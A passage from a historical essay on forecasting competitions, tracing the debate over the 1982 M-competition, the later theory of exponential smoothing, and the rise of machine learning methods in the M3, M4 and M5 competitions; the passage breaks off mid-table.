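Fildes, who had run the Bayesian forecasts in the competition, accepted this and proposed the geometric mean, which multiplies the n squared errors together and takes the nth root. In the example, the two methods then tie in either unit. Bayesian forecasting had the best mean squared error in the competition, and Gardner had recommended it partly for that reason. Fildes found that Bayesian forecasting did not beat exponential smoothing on the geometric mean, and this is easier to believe because he was reporting against his own entry.

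Makridakis defended averaging more generally. He pointed out that a company reports a single figure for sales growth, such as 4.5 percent, even if it sells both tables and refrigerators, and that nobody rejects accounting for that reason. He also noted that medians, ranks and "percentage better" scores avoid some of the problems of averaging, and that some sophisticated methods did poorly on those measures too.

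Robert McLaughlin, a forecasting consultant, wanted to judge methods instead by the share of a series' change they predict. If the naive forecast misses by 10 percent on average and another method misses by 8 percent, that method has predicted 20 percent of the change. On 68 monthly series, the naive forecast missed by 20 percent and the best method predicted 38 percent of the change. Once McLaughlin removed the seasonal pattern from the comparison, only six of 15 methods beat the naive forecast. Both simple and complex methods had gained most of their advantage by predicting the seasons. This weakens the case for complex methods, but most of the simple ones also added little to Naive 2, the seasonally adjusted naive forecast.

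David Pack, a Box-Jenkins forecaster at Union Carbide, objected that the competition's forecasts for each series started from only one date. He took the airline passenger data from Box and Jenkins's textbook, used their model to forecast from seven successive months, and measured the squared error over the year after each. The error from the worst starting month was 2.4 times as large as the error from the best.

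Carbone and Andersen checked whether this mattered for the competition. They took the Box-Jenkins and Automatic AEP models for the 111 series and moved the starting date forward one period at a time, without re-estimating the models. This gave 1,528 one-step forecasts per method instead of 111.

| Percentage error | Box-Jenkins, one date | Automatic AEP, one date | Box-Jenkins, many dates | Automatic AEP, many dates |
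|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 10.3 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 10.2 |
| Median | 5.3 | 4.6 | 5.2 | 5.4 |

The differences are minor, as Carbone said, but the order of the two methods reversed in favour of Box-Jenkins on both measures. Pack was right that one starting date is not enough to decide a close comparison, although the test revealed no large advantage hidden by the original design.

Using the geometric mean of the squared one-step errors, Andersen found that the more complex techniques, particularly his own method, Box-Jenkins, were a little better at short-term forecasts on quarterly and monthly series, much as Newbold and Granger had found. At longer horizons the choice of method hardly mattered. In 2004 Makridakis recalled Andersen admitting that Box-Jenkins was no better than simple exponential smoothing, but Andersen's published reply was more qualified.

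Several commentators reasonably objected that the 1982 paper was hard to read. Pack estimated that its tables contained about 17,000 numbers, and Newbold joked that the main thing he had learned from them was the value of aspirin. Makridakis explained that with each revision, participants had demanded the tables in which their own methods did well.

### The series were not a random sample

Newbold argued that nobody can draw a random sample from all time series, so the significance tests in the 1982 paper had no proper basis. Gwilym Jenkins had raised the same problem in an article the year before. Fildes replied that most experiments have this problem. Agricultural researchers, for example, don't begin with "random fields" or "random bags of fertilizer". They assume that their fields don't differ from others in important ways, and revise that assumption if later results are hard to explain.

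*Are forecasting competitions data representative of the reality* later compared the 100,000 series in the fourth M-competition with older collections that researchers had used as benchmarks, and concluded that many of the older collections may indeed differ from real-world data. This conclusion depends on the fourth competition's series being representative, which is an assumption, since Makridakis organised that competition too. Hyndman also points out that every value in the 1982 data was positive, although real series often include zeros and negative numbers.

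This objection applies equally to the evidence for complex methods. Newbold and Granger's 106 series were not a random sample, nor were the few examples that usually accompanied a new method. Andersen complained that every proposed technique came with examples in which it beat all the others. To show that sophisticated methods don't always forecast better, Makridakis needed only a large and varied set of series on which they didn't. Predicting which method will suit a particular company also requires the company's data to resemble the competition's.

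### The competitors worked blind

Jenkins said in the 1974 discussion that "model building is best done by the human brain". Newbold developed the point in 1983, noting that a computer had produced the forecasts for 22 of the 24 methods without human involvement, whereas anyone making an important forecast thinks about the subject and plots the data first. He asked whether the competition had compared alternatives that nobody would use. Pack added that an hour of an analyst's time is cheap when a company needs to forecast a few very important series.

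Carbone replied that the purpose had been to compare methods, not forecasters. Fildes disagreed with Newbold about practice, arguing that a firm that forecasts thousands of products every week cannot give each one individual attention, so most forecasting is automatic and should be. Makridakis imagined a manufacturer with a thousand items and inventory costs of $500 million a year. A more accurate automatic method that cut those costs by 10 percent would save $50 million a year. These replies are convincing for inventory control, but they don't address Pack's case of the few important series.

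Lola Lopes, a cognitive psychologist among the commentators, drew on an experiment in which she and Gregg Oden showed people 500 strings of eight symbols, using two kinds of symbol. Half of the strings were random. In the others, each symbol tended either to repeat the one before or to differ from it. People were better at telling the random strings from the others when they were told which tendency to look for, or told after each string whether they had been right. Lopes compared forecasting programs to the people who were told neither. She suggested building the knowledge of experienced forecasters into the programs, including what causes a series to change.

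Makridakis organised the M2-competition, published in 1993, to answer this objection. In 2004 he described it as 22 case studies with real data in real time, in which participants could ask the companies for information about the series, and he said the results were the same again. In the 1997 paper, Makridakis and Hibon reported that single exponential smoothing on seasonally adjusted data had a lower average percentage error than Box-Jenkins in M2, overall and at most horizons. Naive 2 also beat Box-Jenkins, by a smaller margin. Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020) count M2 among the competitions in which simple smoothing was more accurate than ARIMA models.

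M2 is good evidence that context did not make the Box-Jenkins method competitive. But 22 case studies are too few to rule out a modest benefit from knowing the business, and Makridakis was again judging a dispute he was part of. M2 also doesn't contradict Newbold's more cautious advice that even someone who intends to use exponential smoothing should plot the series first, since a data-entry error or a factory closure can ruin any method's forecast.

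### Case studies would teach more

Newbold called the 1982 study "the forecasting competition to end all forecasting competitions" and hoped it would be the last. He argued that competitions spend a little effort on each of many series, and that someone with a particular problem learns little from the overall results. He wanted researchers to spend a lot of effort on one problem at a time and publish their reasoning. Emanuel Parzen and H. J. Newton, who had entered the competition, agreed that journals should encourage such studies and thought organisations should compare methods on their own series.

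Makridakis asked why large comparisons were worth publishing in 1974, when Newbold and Granger made one, but no longer needed in 1983. He thought case studies could suggest hypotheses but could not test them. Chatfield and Prothero's careful case study had ended in a quarrel over whether they had used the method correctly. Winkler compared forecasters to investment analysts, who may study individual shares closely and still do better to buy several. Knowing a series well can help a forecaster find promising methods, but Winkler would average a few of them rather than trust anyone to pick the best.

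A single series can't show which method is more accurate in general, but Newbold had a stronger case for studying individual series closely to explain results. He had discovered the effect of outliers by examining series on which his methods gave surprising results, and he asked the competitors to do the same so they could learn why a method lost and whether it could be repaired.

### Where the Box-Jenkins method lost accuracy

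In the 1983 commentaries, Gardner noticed that Lewandowski's method, the best at long horizons, usually forecast a trend that gradually weakened. Most other methods extended the trend at full strength and overshot. Armstrong and Lusk recommended testing one component of a method at a time, and one of the hypotheses they listed was that weakening the trend would improve long-range forecasts.

The dispute over Box-Jenkins was still going on. *In defense of ARIMA modeling* (Pack, 1990) responded to two decades of studies that had found ARIMA models no more accurate than simpler and older methods.

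Makridakis and Hibon's 1997 tests, in which damping the trend beat differencing, supported the hypothesis about weakening trends. One of the damping methods came from Gardner and Ed McKenzie. It multiplies the trend by a further factor φ, less than 1, for each step ahead:

forecast for h periods ahead = level + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h) × trend

Suppose a series has been rising by 2 a month. An undamped trend adds 12 to the forecast after six months and 36 after eighteen. With φ = 0.8, a damped trend adds 5.9 after six months, 7.9 after eighteen, and never more than 8. If the growth continues, the damped forecast will be far too low, but on the competition's series damping was on average the safer assumption.

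Replacing differencing with a fitted straight line had little effect on accuracy. Differencing was slightly better at short horizons and the line at long ones, which suggests that the main fault was extending the trend without damping it, however the trend was estimated.

In 1979 Durbin suggested applying the Box-Jenkins method to seasonally adjusted data, since smoothing did so well on such data. Newbold supported the idea in 1983 and guessed that ARIMA models would do equally well. Makridakis and Hibon found that seasonal adjustment consistently improved the ARIMA forecasts, but the gains were small and not statistically significant. Logarithms or similar transformations, used where needed, also helped slightly, and more so at longer horizons, but the gain was significant only at 18 months.

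They also tested the part of the method that takes the most skill, which is choosing a model from the autocorrelations and checking that its errors look random. They skipped this step and used the same small model for every series, after seasonal adjustment. They tried three such models, which forecast from the last value, the last two values, or the last value and the last error. All three did at least as well as the models that the automatic Box-Jenkins program selected. This fits Newbold's experience that the diagnostic check rarely found a problem. It also explains why the analyst's expertise had mattered so little, since the step that required it did not improve the forecasts.

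The diagnosis showed that the statisticians were right that this family of models could compete with simple methods once someone repaired the trend step, but wrong to trust the procedure for choosing among the models.

### Verdict on each objection

| Objection | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The analyst lacked skill | Wrong for data like these |
| The true model must forecast best | Wrong when the forecaster has to estimate the model from a short series, right when there is enough data |
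| Errors cannot be averaged across unlike series | Right about mean squared error, which had flattered Bayesian forecasting, but wrong as a reason to dismiss the competition |
| One starting date is not enough | Right, and it matters when two methods are close |
| The series are not a random sample | Right about the significance tests, but no help to the claim that complex methods forecast better |
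| The competitors worked blind | Weakened by M2, but still open for a few important series that someone knows well |
| Case studies would teach more | Right about finding out why a method fails, wrong about choosing between methods |

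## How long did acceptance take, and what changed?

Forecasting researchers incorporated the 1982 result into their work within a few years. They founded journals and conferences that required authors to test methods on held-out data. Most time series theorists in statistics and econometrics ignored the competitions. Exponential smoothing, the simple method that had done so well, had no general statistical theory until about twenty years after the first competition.

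### A field with its own journals

Makridakis told Fildes and Nikolopoulos that forecasting did not exist as a field in the mid-1970s, and that editors asked him what subject his textbook belonged to. The book sold well, companies were interested, and he decided to create the field himself. According to the International Institute of Forecasters' own history, Makridakis, Armstrong, Fildes and Carbone founded it in 1979 with support from INSEAD. It held its first annual symposium in 1981 and enrolled its first members in 1982. Wiley's *Journal of Forecasting* carried the M-competition paper in its first volume. After talks with Wiley about the journal's future failed in 1985, the institute launched a second journal, the *International Journal of Forecasting*, with Elsevier. Makridakis later called the break a big mistake, while Fildes thought having two journals had helped the field.

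Forecasters' quick acceptance was partly due to who they were. Three of the four founders had co-written the 1982 paper, and the fourth, Armstrong, had arranged the published debate about it. A statistician who thought the competitions worthless had little reason to join. Still, at least one critic changed sides. *A Brief History of Forecasting Competitions* (Hyndman, 2020) lists Chatfield, who had questioned Makridakis and Hibon's skill in 1979, as one of seven co-authors of the 1993 report on the M2-competition.

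### What forecasters changed

Hyndman credits the 1982 paper with four changes in forecasting research. Researchers paid more attention to which models forecast well and less to the models' mathematical properties. They looked for ways to automate forecasting, became aware of the danger of overfitting, and began to treat forecasting as a different problem from time series analysis.

Writings from the 1980s support his account. Gardner and Makridakis (1988), in *The Future of Forecasting*, listed five things that researchers had expected on theoretical grounds:

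1. A model that fits the past better will forecast better.
2. The best model for one step ahead will also be best further ahead.
3. Models that update their parameters will beat models with fixed ones.
4. More complexity will bring more accuracy.
5. Econometric models will beat models that use only a series' own past.

They wrote that evidence since 1980 had challenged all five, although the fifth was still in dispute. Armstrong had concluded that econometric models were no better at short-term forecasts, and Fildes had replied that many of the models in Armstrong's evidence were badly built.

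Gardner and Makridakis also proposed eight standards for empirical studies. They asked researchers to test on held-back data, compare every method with a naive or other simple benchmark, use several accuracy measures, share their data, and report how much effort a method takes. They also asked for forecasts from successive starting dates and for random samples where possible, both in response to objections from 1983.

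Armstrong edited the *International Journal of Forecasting* until 1989. In his farewell editorial, *Reflections on Forecasting in the 1980's* (Armstrong, 1989), he wrote that researchers who presented evidence only for their own approach had not fared well, and that those who withheld data and methods tended to be ignored. He may have been flattering his field, but he later reported in *Should We Redesign Forecasting Competitions?* (Armstrong, 2001) that, in a count from the late 1980s, nearly 60 percent of the empirical papers in the two forecasting journals tested competing hypotheses, which he considered uncommon in management science. This suggests that comparison had become normal within seven years of the competition, though a paper can compare two complex methods and still leave out the simple baseline.

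Armstrong's journal also let authors request a review of a study's design with the results withheld, so that referees could not reject a paper because they disliked its findings. Few authors used this option, though it might have helped Makridakis in the 1970s.

Some statisticians dismissed forecast combination in 1974, but it later gained respectability too. *The 25th International Symposium on Forecasting* (International Institute of Forecasters, 2005), the programme of that year's meeting, lists a featured panel on 25 years of combining forecasts.

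The clearest sign of approval was a vote at the institute's conference that, according to Makridakis, named the 1982 paper the field's favourite of the last 25 years. He told Fildes and Nikolopoulos that this was his greatest vindication. The vote more likely took place in 2005 than in 2004. The interview was held in October 2004, but its edited text places the vote in San Antonio, where the institute met in June 2005, and the 2004 meeting was in Sydney. By 2021 the old objections could be seen as funny. The International Institute of Forecasters' *International Journal of Forecasting announces best papers from the M4 special issue* (2021) quotes a nomination that praised Hyndman's history for its "(now) humorous quotes" from the statisticians of 1979.

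These verdicts come from people who attended the institute's meetings, and attendance had fallen. Fildes recalled about 1,000 people in Philadelphia in 1983 and 350 in Sydney. Makridakis thought the advice was partly to blame. Forecasters told companies to use simple methods and, if in doubt, to combine several. Companies needed little expertise to do this, so the advice left few opportunities for consulting, and the field had added little since. The *International Journal of Forecasting* had also become less relevant to managers. The institute's president wrote in 2005 that the journal had little to offer a practitioner without a doctorate, and the institute started a magazine, *Foresight*, for such readers.

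### Theorists carried on as before

Fildes and Makridakis measured the result's influence outside their own field in *The Impact of Empirical Accuracy Studies On Time Series Analysis and Forecasting* (1995). They reviewed two decades of empirical research and compared its findings with the predictions of accepted statistical theory. They then used citation analysis and found that little theoretical work had taken the findings into account. The dominant approach in time series statistics had therefore made little or no progress towards better out-of-sample accuracy.

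They mainly criticized the assumption of constancy, which is that the process behind a series stays the same over the period of the data and the forecast. Most time series theory assumed this or the stronger condition of stationarity. They urged theorists to re-examine these assumptions and to work on robust models, which still forecast acceptably when their assumptions are wrong. Makridakis later said that they had trouble publishing this review too, because mainstream statisticians would not accept that the future always differs from the past.

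A quarter of a century later, Fildes (2020) wrote in *Learning from Forecasting Competitions* that the shock of the early competitions had been "very much temporary". He examined more recent citations and found that researchers outside the forecasting community still neglected the competitions.

Citations can show that theorists did not use the competitions, but not why. A theorist may have rejected the findings, never heard of them, or been working on a question they didn't affect. Theorists could also deal with overfitting without citing Makridakis. In the early 1970s, Hirotugu Akaike had proposed a criterion that penalises a model for each extra parameter, and statisticians used it widely. Fildes and Makridakis were also counting references to work that included their own. Their conclusion that theorists ignored the competitions is probably right, but the citation counts are weaker evidence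 that theorists ignored overfitting.

Forecasters criticised competitions too, and Fildes had become a "competition sceptic" by 2001. In his 2020 article he compared the daily business series in the fourth M-competition with 2,000 daily retail series from his own research. Exponential smoothing had an average sMAPE of 1.7 percent on the competition's series and 11.1 percent on the retail series. He concluded that a company should use competition results to shortlist methods and then compare them on its own data.

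### The econometricians' explanation

The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry explained the success of simple methods in two books in the late 1990s, *Forecasting Economic Time Series* and *Forecasting Non-stationary Economic Time Series*. They observed that economies change abruptly, for instance after an oil shock or a new tax, and concluded that shifts in the average level around which a series moves do the most damage to forecasts.

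Suppose each value of a series equals 50, plus half the previous value, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 4. The series fluctuates around 100, and a forecaster who knows this rule exactly will beat the naive forecast. Then an event raises the 50 to 60, and the series settles around 120. The forecaster has not noticed and keeps adding 50, so the forecasts are 10 too low on average. The table shows the expected squared errors for forecasts one step ahead.

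| Period | Forecaster using the old rule | Naive forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 16 | 21 |
| First period after it | 116 | 121 |
| Second period | 116 | 46 |
| Third period | 116 | 28 |
| Much later | 116 | 21 |

Neither method predicts the shift. The naive forecast recovers within a few periods because it starts from the latest value, while the old rule keeps pulling its forecasts towards an average that no longer applies. One remedy is intercept correction, which adds the latest error to the next forecast. Here it would cut the expected squared error from 116 to 32 after the shift, but raise it from 16 to 32 in calm periods.

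On this account, simple methods do well because they adapt, not because they have few parameters. The historical average is even simpler than exponential smoothing, but it would fail badly after the shift. Exponential smoothing both adapts and has few parameters, so it is hard to use the competition results to separate this explanation from the one in the previous section, that complex models lose accuracy because their parameters are hard to estimate from short series.

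The explanation fits econometric models better than Box-Jenkins models. Econometric models often include an estimated long-run average or relationship that forecasts return to. Most Box-Jenkins models for business series forecast changes from the latest value, so they recover from a shift in level much as the naive forecast does. They become less accurate when the growth rate shifts, because they keep adding growth that has stopped. This is consistent with the finding that damping the trend recovered much of their lost accuracy.

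Clements and Hendry reached a conclusion close to that of Makridakis, who told Fildes and Nikolopoulos that simple methods do well because unexpected events and structural changes keep disrupting past patterns. Clements and Hendry also built a theory of forecasting that does not assume constancy, as Fildes and Makridakis had asked theorists to do. Hendry was still working on the subject in 2021, when he published *Forecasting Principles from Experience with Forecasting Competitions* with Jennifer Castle and Jurgen Doornik. The neglect was therefore not total, even in econometrics.

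Many theorists also had aims other than forecasting. A central bank may want to know how a higher interest rate would affect unemployment, and the naive forecast can't be used to estimate that, however accurate it is. A referee of Fildes's 2020 article similarly asked why researchers in other fields should be expected to respond to the competitions. Fildes replied in a footnote that testing predictions is central to the scientific method, so good science requires suitable benchmarks.

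The example above shows the limit of Fildes's reply. The old rule forecasts far worse than the naive method after the shift, but it is still correct that half of each value carries over to the next. A poor forecast shows that something in a model is wrong, but that may not be the part the economist cares about. Fildes's reply still holds for anyone who recommends a model for forecasting.

### Why exponential smoothing needed a model

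In his abstract for the 2005 symposium of the International Institute of Forecasters, Gardner recalled that when he reviewed exponential smoothing in 1985, many people thought it should be disregarded. Some considered it a special case of ARIMA modelling, and others considered it an ad hoc procedure with no statistical rationale.

The second complaint was partly justified. A method is a rule for computing a forecast, whereas a statistical model describes how the data arise, including the random part. Many statistical tools require a model, including those that calculate how probable the observed data are and how far the next value might stray from the forecast. A warehouse manager who expects to sell 104.5 units needs to know that possible error to decide how many extra to keep in stock. Simple exponential smoothing had an ARIMA model behind it, but some popular variants did not, including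 the version of Holt-Winters that multiplies by a seasonal factor.

Ralph Snyder of Monash University laid some of the groundwork in 1988. In *Statistical Foundations of Exponential Smoothing* (Snyder, 1988), he justified the smoothing methods with a state-space model that has one main source of randomness. A state-space model describes a series through quantities that nobody observes directly, such as its current level, and how they change over time. For simple exponential smoothing, the model has two equations:

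value = previous level + error

new level = previous level + α × error

The error is random, with an average of zero. Since the error equals the value minus the previous level, the second equation becomes α × value + (1 − α) × previous level, which is the smoothing formula. The forecasts are therefore the same as before, but α now has a meaning, which is the share of each error that lasts. If sales come in 10 units above the forecast and α is 0.5, the model treats 5 of those units as a lasting rise and the rest as a one-off.

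*A state space framework for automatic forecasting using exponential smoothing methods* (Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues, 2000) did the same for an extended family of smoothing methods, with and without trends and seasonality. It showed that each method's forecasts are identical to those from a state-space model. This gave the methods prediction intervals, a likelihood for comparing models, and a way to simulate possible futures.

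The prediction intervals follow from the two equations. If the errors have variance σ², the forecast h steps ahead has variance

σ² × (1 + (h − 1) × α²)

The extra terms arise because each forecast error between now and then moves the level by α times its size. For the forecast of 104.5, with α = 0.5 and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10, the 95 percent interval is about 85 to 124 for the next value and about 77 to 132 for the value five steps ahead. The manager who stocks 124 units for the next period would run out about one time in forty. These intervals are correct only if the model is right and α is known exactly, so real intervals should be somewhat wider.

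The same paper covers models whose errors are proportional to the forecast. OTexts' *Innovations state space models for exponential smoothing* writes the version for Holt's method as

value = (level + trend) × (1 + relative error)

With a standard deviation of 5 percent, the 95 percent interval is about 20 units either side of a forecast of 200 and about 98 either side of a forecast of 1,000. An additive model would give both forecasts the same margin, which matters when a product's sales are growing fast.

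The likelihood measures how probable the observed data are under a model with given parameters. For the values 100, 110 and 104 and a starting level of 100, the forecast errors are 0, 10 and −1 with α = 0.5, and 0, 10 and −6 with α = 1, the naive forecast. If the errors are normal and additive, the likelihood is highest where the sum of squared errors is lowest, which here is at α = 0.4. Three values are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the procedure is the same for a long series.

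Once every smoothing method has a likelihood, a program can choose among them with Akaike's criterion, the AIC:

AIC = −2 × log of the likelihood + 2 × number of parameters

The program picks the model with the lowest AIC. Suppose a series has 40 values, and simple smoothing leaves a sum of squared errors of 4,000. Holt's method has two more parameters, a starting trend and a weight for updating it, which add a penalty of 4 to its AIC. If Holt's method reduces the sum to 3,700, the better fit lowers its AIC by only 3.1, so the program keeps simple smoothing. A reduction to 3,500 would lower it by 5.3, enough for the program to switch to Holt's method. The penalty guards against overfitting without the program having to set aside any data, which helps when a series is short.

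Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues applied their framework to data from the first and third M-competitions, the same series that had embarrassed theorists. The published version (2002) has 293 citations in EconPapers, an index of economics research. The new theory also answered the criticism that smoothing was only a special case of ARIMA, because versions with multiplicative errors or seasons have no ARIMA equivalent, though the additive versions are special cases. Gardner wrote in 2005 that smoothing methods are optimal for a broader class of models than the ARIMA class.

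The theory behind exponential smoothing therefore came in stages between 1988 and 2002, six to twenty years after the first competition. Statisticians who had wanted a model for the method now had one, and it produced the same point forecasts that had done well in 1982.

### How simple methods became a software default

Companies had used smoothing programs for decades, and in the 1980s Gardner's firm developed one called Autocast. But in 1988 he and Makridakis complained that different programmers' versions of the same forecasting model could give vastly different results. The state-space framework helped because it specifies the equations, how to estimate the parameters, and how to choose among models.

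Hyndman and colleagues then put the methods into free software. The web page for their 2008 book on exponential smoothing lists two R packages, *forecast* and *fable*, that implement the book's methods. A user need only supply a series, and the software fits the suitable smoothing models, picks one with a criterion such as the AIC, and returns forecasts with prediction intervals. The *forecast* package also chooses an ARIMA model automatically, so Box-Jenkins users no longer need to read autocorrelation plots.

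Commercial programs took a similar approach. According to Hyndman, Forecast Pro, whose full algorithm is not public, chooses between an exponential smoothing model and an ARIMA model. It uses the BIC, a criterion that usually penalises extra parameters more heavily than the AIC does. Hyndman thinks Jenkins turned out to be wrong about the need for a human model builder, provided there is enough data.

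Forecasters had fully accepted exponential smoothing by 2008, judging by the strongest sign of acceptance, a change in defaults and theory. They had less success in choosing the right version for each series. Gardner told the 2005 symposium that research on this question was inconclusive, and wrote that it was still difficult to improve on applying a damped trend to every series.

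## Did the finding survive better complex methods?

While exponential smoothing was becoming a software default, neural networks and other machine learning methods lost to simple methods in several comparisons. In 2018, complex methods began to win, mainly by learning from thousands of series at once. Makridakis himself organised the competitions they won and published the results.

### M3 and the Theta method

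Makridakis and Hibon published the results of the third competition, M3, in 2000. The competition had 3,003 series and more participants than before, particularly neural network researchers. According to the University of Nicosia's *M3 competition* page, the organisers reached much the same conclusions as in the first two competitions. *Explaining the Results of the M3 Forecasting Competition* (2001), an econometric commentary, also favoured simpler methods and forecast combination.

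Yet the two most accurate entries did not look simple. Forecast Pro was a commercial program that picks a model for each series, and Theta was a new method that Vassilios Assimakopoulos and Konstantinos Nikolopoulos described in several pages of algebra. When Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2022) recomputed the scores in *Statistical, Machine Learning and Deep Learning forecasting methods*, Theta had an average sMAPE of 13.05 percent and Forecast Pro 13.23, against 13.51 for an average of three smoothing methods, 13.99 for automatic Box-Jenkins and 15.46 for Naive 2.

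Theta starts by fitting a straight line to the seasonally adjusted data. It then builds a second series:

second series = 2 × value − fitted line

The theta method fits a straight line to a time series, then creates a second series by doubling each value's distance from the line, which exaggerates the short-term movements. *Models for optimising the theta method* describes the line as an estimate of the long-term trend and the second series as an approximation of short-term behaviour. The forecaster extends the line, forecasts the second series with simple exponential smoothing, and averages the two forecasts.

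In *Unmasking the Theta Method*, Hyndman and Billah (2001) showed that the method is equivalent to simple exponential smoothing with drift, which adds a constant amount at each step. The series 100, 110, 104 from the first section illustrates this. The fitted line rises by 2 a step and reaches 108.7 for the fourth value. The second series is 97.3, 115.3, 101.3, and smoothing it with α = 0.5 gives 103.8. The average of the two forecasts is 106.25. Smoothing the original series with the same α, and adding a drift of 1 (half the line's slope) at each step, takes the level from 100 to 105.5 to 105.25. Adding the drift once more gives the same forecast, 106.25.

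The winner of M3 was therefore a simple method, though its description was complicated. It extends only half of the fitted trend, which is consistent with the earlier evidence that Box-Jenkins lost accuracy by extending trends in full.

### Neural networks lose to simple methods

A neural network passes its inputs, such as the last few values of a series, through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, and it learns the weights from data. It can represent patterns that exponential smoothing cannot, but the one neural network in M3 had an average error of 14.1 percent, about the same as Box-Jenkins.

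Crone, Hibon and Nikolopoulos (2011), in *Advances in forecasting with neural networks?*, reported on NN3, a competition that reused some of M3's monthly industry series to measure ten years of progress. The results only partly favored simple methods. Among the 59 submissions, only one neural network had a lower sMAPE than damped-trend smoothing, a simple method. But a new and complex statistical method beat all the benchmarks, and averages of several machine learning methods did better than averages of statistical ones. On short seasonal series, the hardest group, a type of neural network beat everything else.

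Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018), in *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*, ran a larger test. They had read a paper claiming very accurate forecasts of stock prices, which are close to random walks, and asked its authors and the journal's editor for the details needed to replicate it, but never received them. They then compared ten machine learning methods with eight statistical ones on 1,045 monthly series from M3, holding back the last 18 months of each.

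Over the 18 months, Theta had the lowest average error by sMAPE, 10.9 percent. The best machine learning method, a Bayesian neural network, scored 12.1 percent and Naive 2 scored 12.8 percent. The gap was smaller by MASE, on which the Bayesian network beat simple smoothing. For forecasts one month ahead, Naive 2 beat half of the machine learning methods. An LSTM, a neural network with a memory for sequences, fitted past data more closely than any statistical method but forecast worst of all. The standard neural network took about 246 times as long to compute as the naive forecast, while Theta took 1.7 times as long.

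Assimakopoulos had co-invented Theta, so he had a stake in the result. Readers of Andrew Gelman's statistics blog made other objections under a post titled *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*. One pointed out that the study favoured the statistical methods by taking the best ones from M3 and testing them on M3 data. The same reader found that the software behind two of the networks dated from 1995, and argued that series of 81 to 126 values were too short for machine learning. Another called the comparison worthless and suggested that the researchers try to win on Kaggle, which hosts data science contests.

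The objection about M3 is fair, but it doesn't explain the success of Naive 2, which nobody had picked for its accuracy. Makridakis and his co-authors agreed that longer series might suit machine learning better. The study shows that a neural network does badly when it learns only from one short series, but it provides little evidence about networks that learn from many series.

### M4 and learning across series

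M4, the fourth competition, compared 61 methods on 100,000 time series. *The M4 Competition* (2018) reports that none of the six entries that used only machine learning beat the benchmark, an average of three kinds of exponential smoothing, and only one beat Naive 2. But the winner, a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network, had an sMAPE close to 10 percent lower than the benchmark's. The runner-up averaged seven statistical methods and one machine learning method, using weights set by a machine learning algorithm.

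Smyl (2020), in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*, explains the winning entry, which he built at Uber:

1. Exponential smoothing formulas track the level and seasonal factors of each series. Every series has its own smoothing weights.
2. The program divides each value by the level and the seasonal factor and takes the logarithm, so that large and small series are on the same scale.
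3. A neural network that has learned from many series forecasts the next values on this scale, including any trend.
4. The program converts the forecasts back to the original scale and averages those from several versions of the network.

Suppose a shop's sales have a level of 200 and a December factor of 1.1, and the network's output for December is 0.02. The forecast is 200 × 1.1 × e^0.02, or about 224. The program fits the smoothing weights and the network together, so it can adjust the smoothing to suit the network.

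Learning across series can reduce the estimation error that had made simple methods so hard to beat. In the earlier example of eight values with a slope of 0.5, the correct straight line had an expected squared error of 161, of which 48 came from error in its estimated slope. Ignoring the trend gave only 118. If 100 such series share the same slope and have independent noise, the forecaster can estimate one slope from all of them. The 48 then shrinks to about 0.5, and the line's expected squared error falls to 113. Ten series are enough to make the line more accurate than ignoring the trend. If the slopes differ, however, a shared estimate will be wrong for most series, and the gain shrinks or disappears.

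Simple methods still did well in M4. Twelve of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations, mostly of statistical methods. One of these, the median of four fairly simple methods, came sixth and was only slightly less accurate than the runner-up.

Forecasters revised their views. In 2020, Makridakis, Hyndman and colleagues wrote that newer evidence had overturned Armstrong's 2006 conclusion that neural networks forecast poorly. They also ran the best available methods from M1, M3 and M4 on the data from all three competitions. The M4 runner-up, which Hyndman had helped to design, did best on nearly every measure, but a plain average of automatic exponential smoothing and automatic ARIMA was almost as accurate by MASE and faster to compute. Fildes wrote in *Learning from Forecasting Competitions* that M4 had rehabilitated complex methods, but he called it "fanciful" to think that off-the-shelf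 machine learning would automatically improve accuracy.

### M5 and gradient-boosted trees

In the M5 competition, held on Kaggle in 2020, 5,507 teams forecast Walmart's daily sales 28 days ahead (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020, *The M5 Accuracy competition*). The data covered 3,049 products in ten stores, plus totals for departments, stores, states and other groupings, for 42,840 series in all. Teams also received data on prices, promotions and special events.

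The best benchmark in the M5 competition forecast each product in each store with exponential smoothing and added up the results to get the totals. The winner's error was 22.4 percent lower, and each of the top 50 teams beat the benchmark by more than 14 percent. The winners' margins in M3 and M4 had been below 10 percent.

Gradient-boosted trees did particularly well in M5. A decision tree makes a forecast from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the day is a Saturday or the price has just fallen. Gradient boosting adds many small trees one after another, each trained to predict the errors left by the earlier ones. *Blending gradient boosted trees and neural networks for point and probabilistic forecasting* (2023) describes the success of machine learning in M5 as the opposite of what previous M-competitions had found. Part of the teams' margin over the benchmark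 probably came from extra information, since the benchmark used only each series' past sales while the teams could also use prices, promotions and patterns across products.

Still, only 415 teams, or 7.5 percent, beat exponential smoothing, and just over half lost even to the naive forecast. If every team had picked its best submission for the final scoring, 672 would have beaten exponential smoothing, so at least 257 teams misjudged which of their submissions was best.

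Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, found that the winner beat exponential smoothing on only 58.5 percent of the series. On 19.3 percent, exponential smoothing beat all top five teams. The winner's overall margin could still be 22.4 percent because the organisers gave equal weight to 12 levels of aggregation, so the 30,490 noisy series for single products in single stores made up only a twelfth of the score.

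Kolassa, who works for the software company SAP, also doubted that the extra accuracy was worth much to a shop. If a store has none of a product left and can order only packs of eight, it will order one pack whether it forecasts sales of four units or six. Of 929 products at one European retailer, only 168 came in packs of one. He thought accuracy mattered more during promotions, when sales are much larger than a pack.

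### The cost of deep learning

After 2018, critics told Makridakis in emails and on Twitter that his comparison had ignored deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. He replied that no mature software for it had existed when he did the work in early 2017. In their 2022 paper, Makridakis and colleagues tested four kinds of deep network on the same 1,045 series. They trained 50 copies of each kind on all the series and took the median of the 200 forecasts. They compared this with the median of the forecasts from automatic exponential smoothing and automatic ARIMA. The table shows sMAPE in percent and the minutes needed to train the methods and forecast every series.

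| Method | 1 month ahead | 18 months ahead | Average | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive 2 | 10.65 | 16.56 | 12.71 | 1 |
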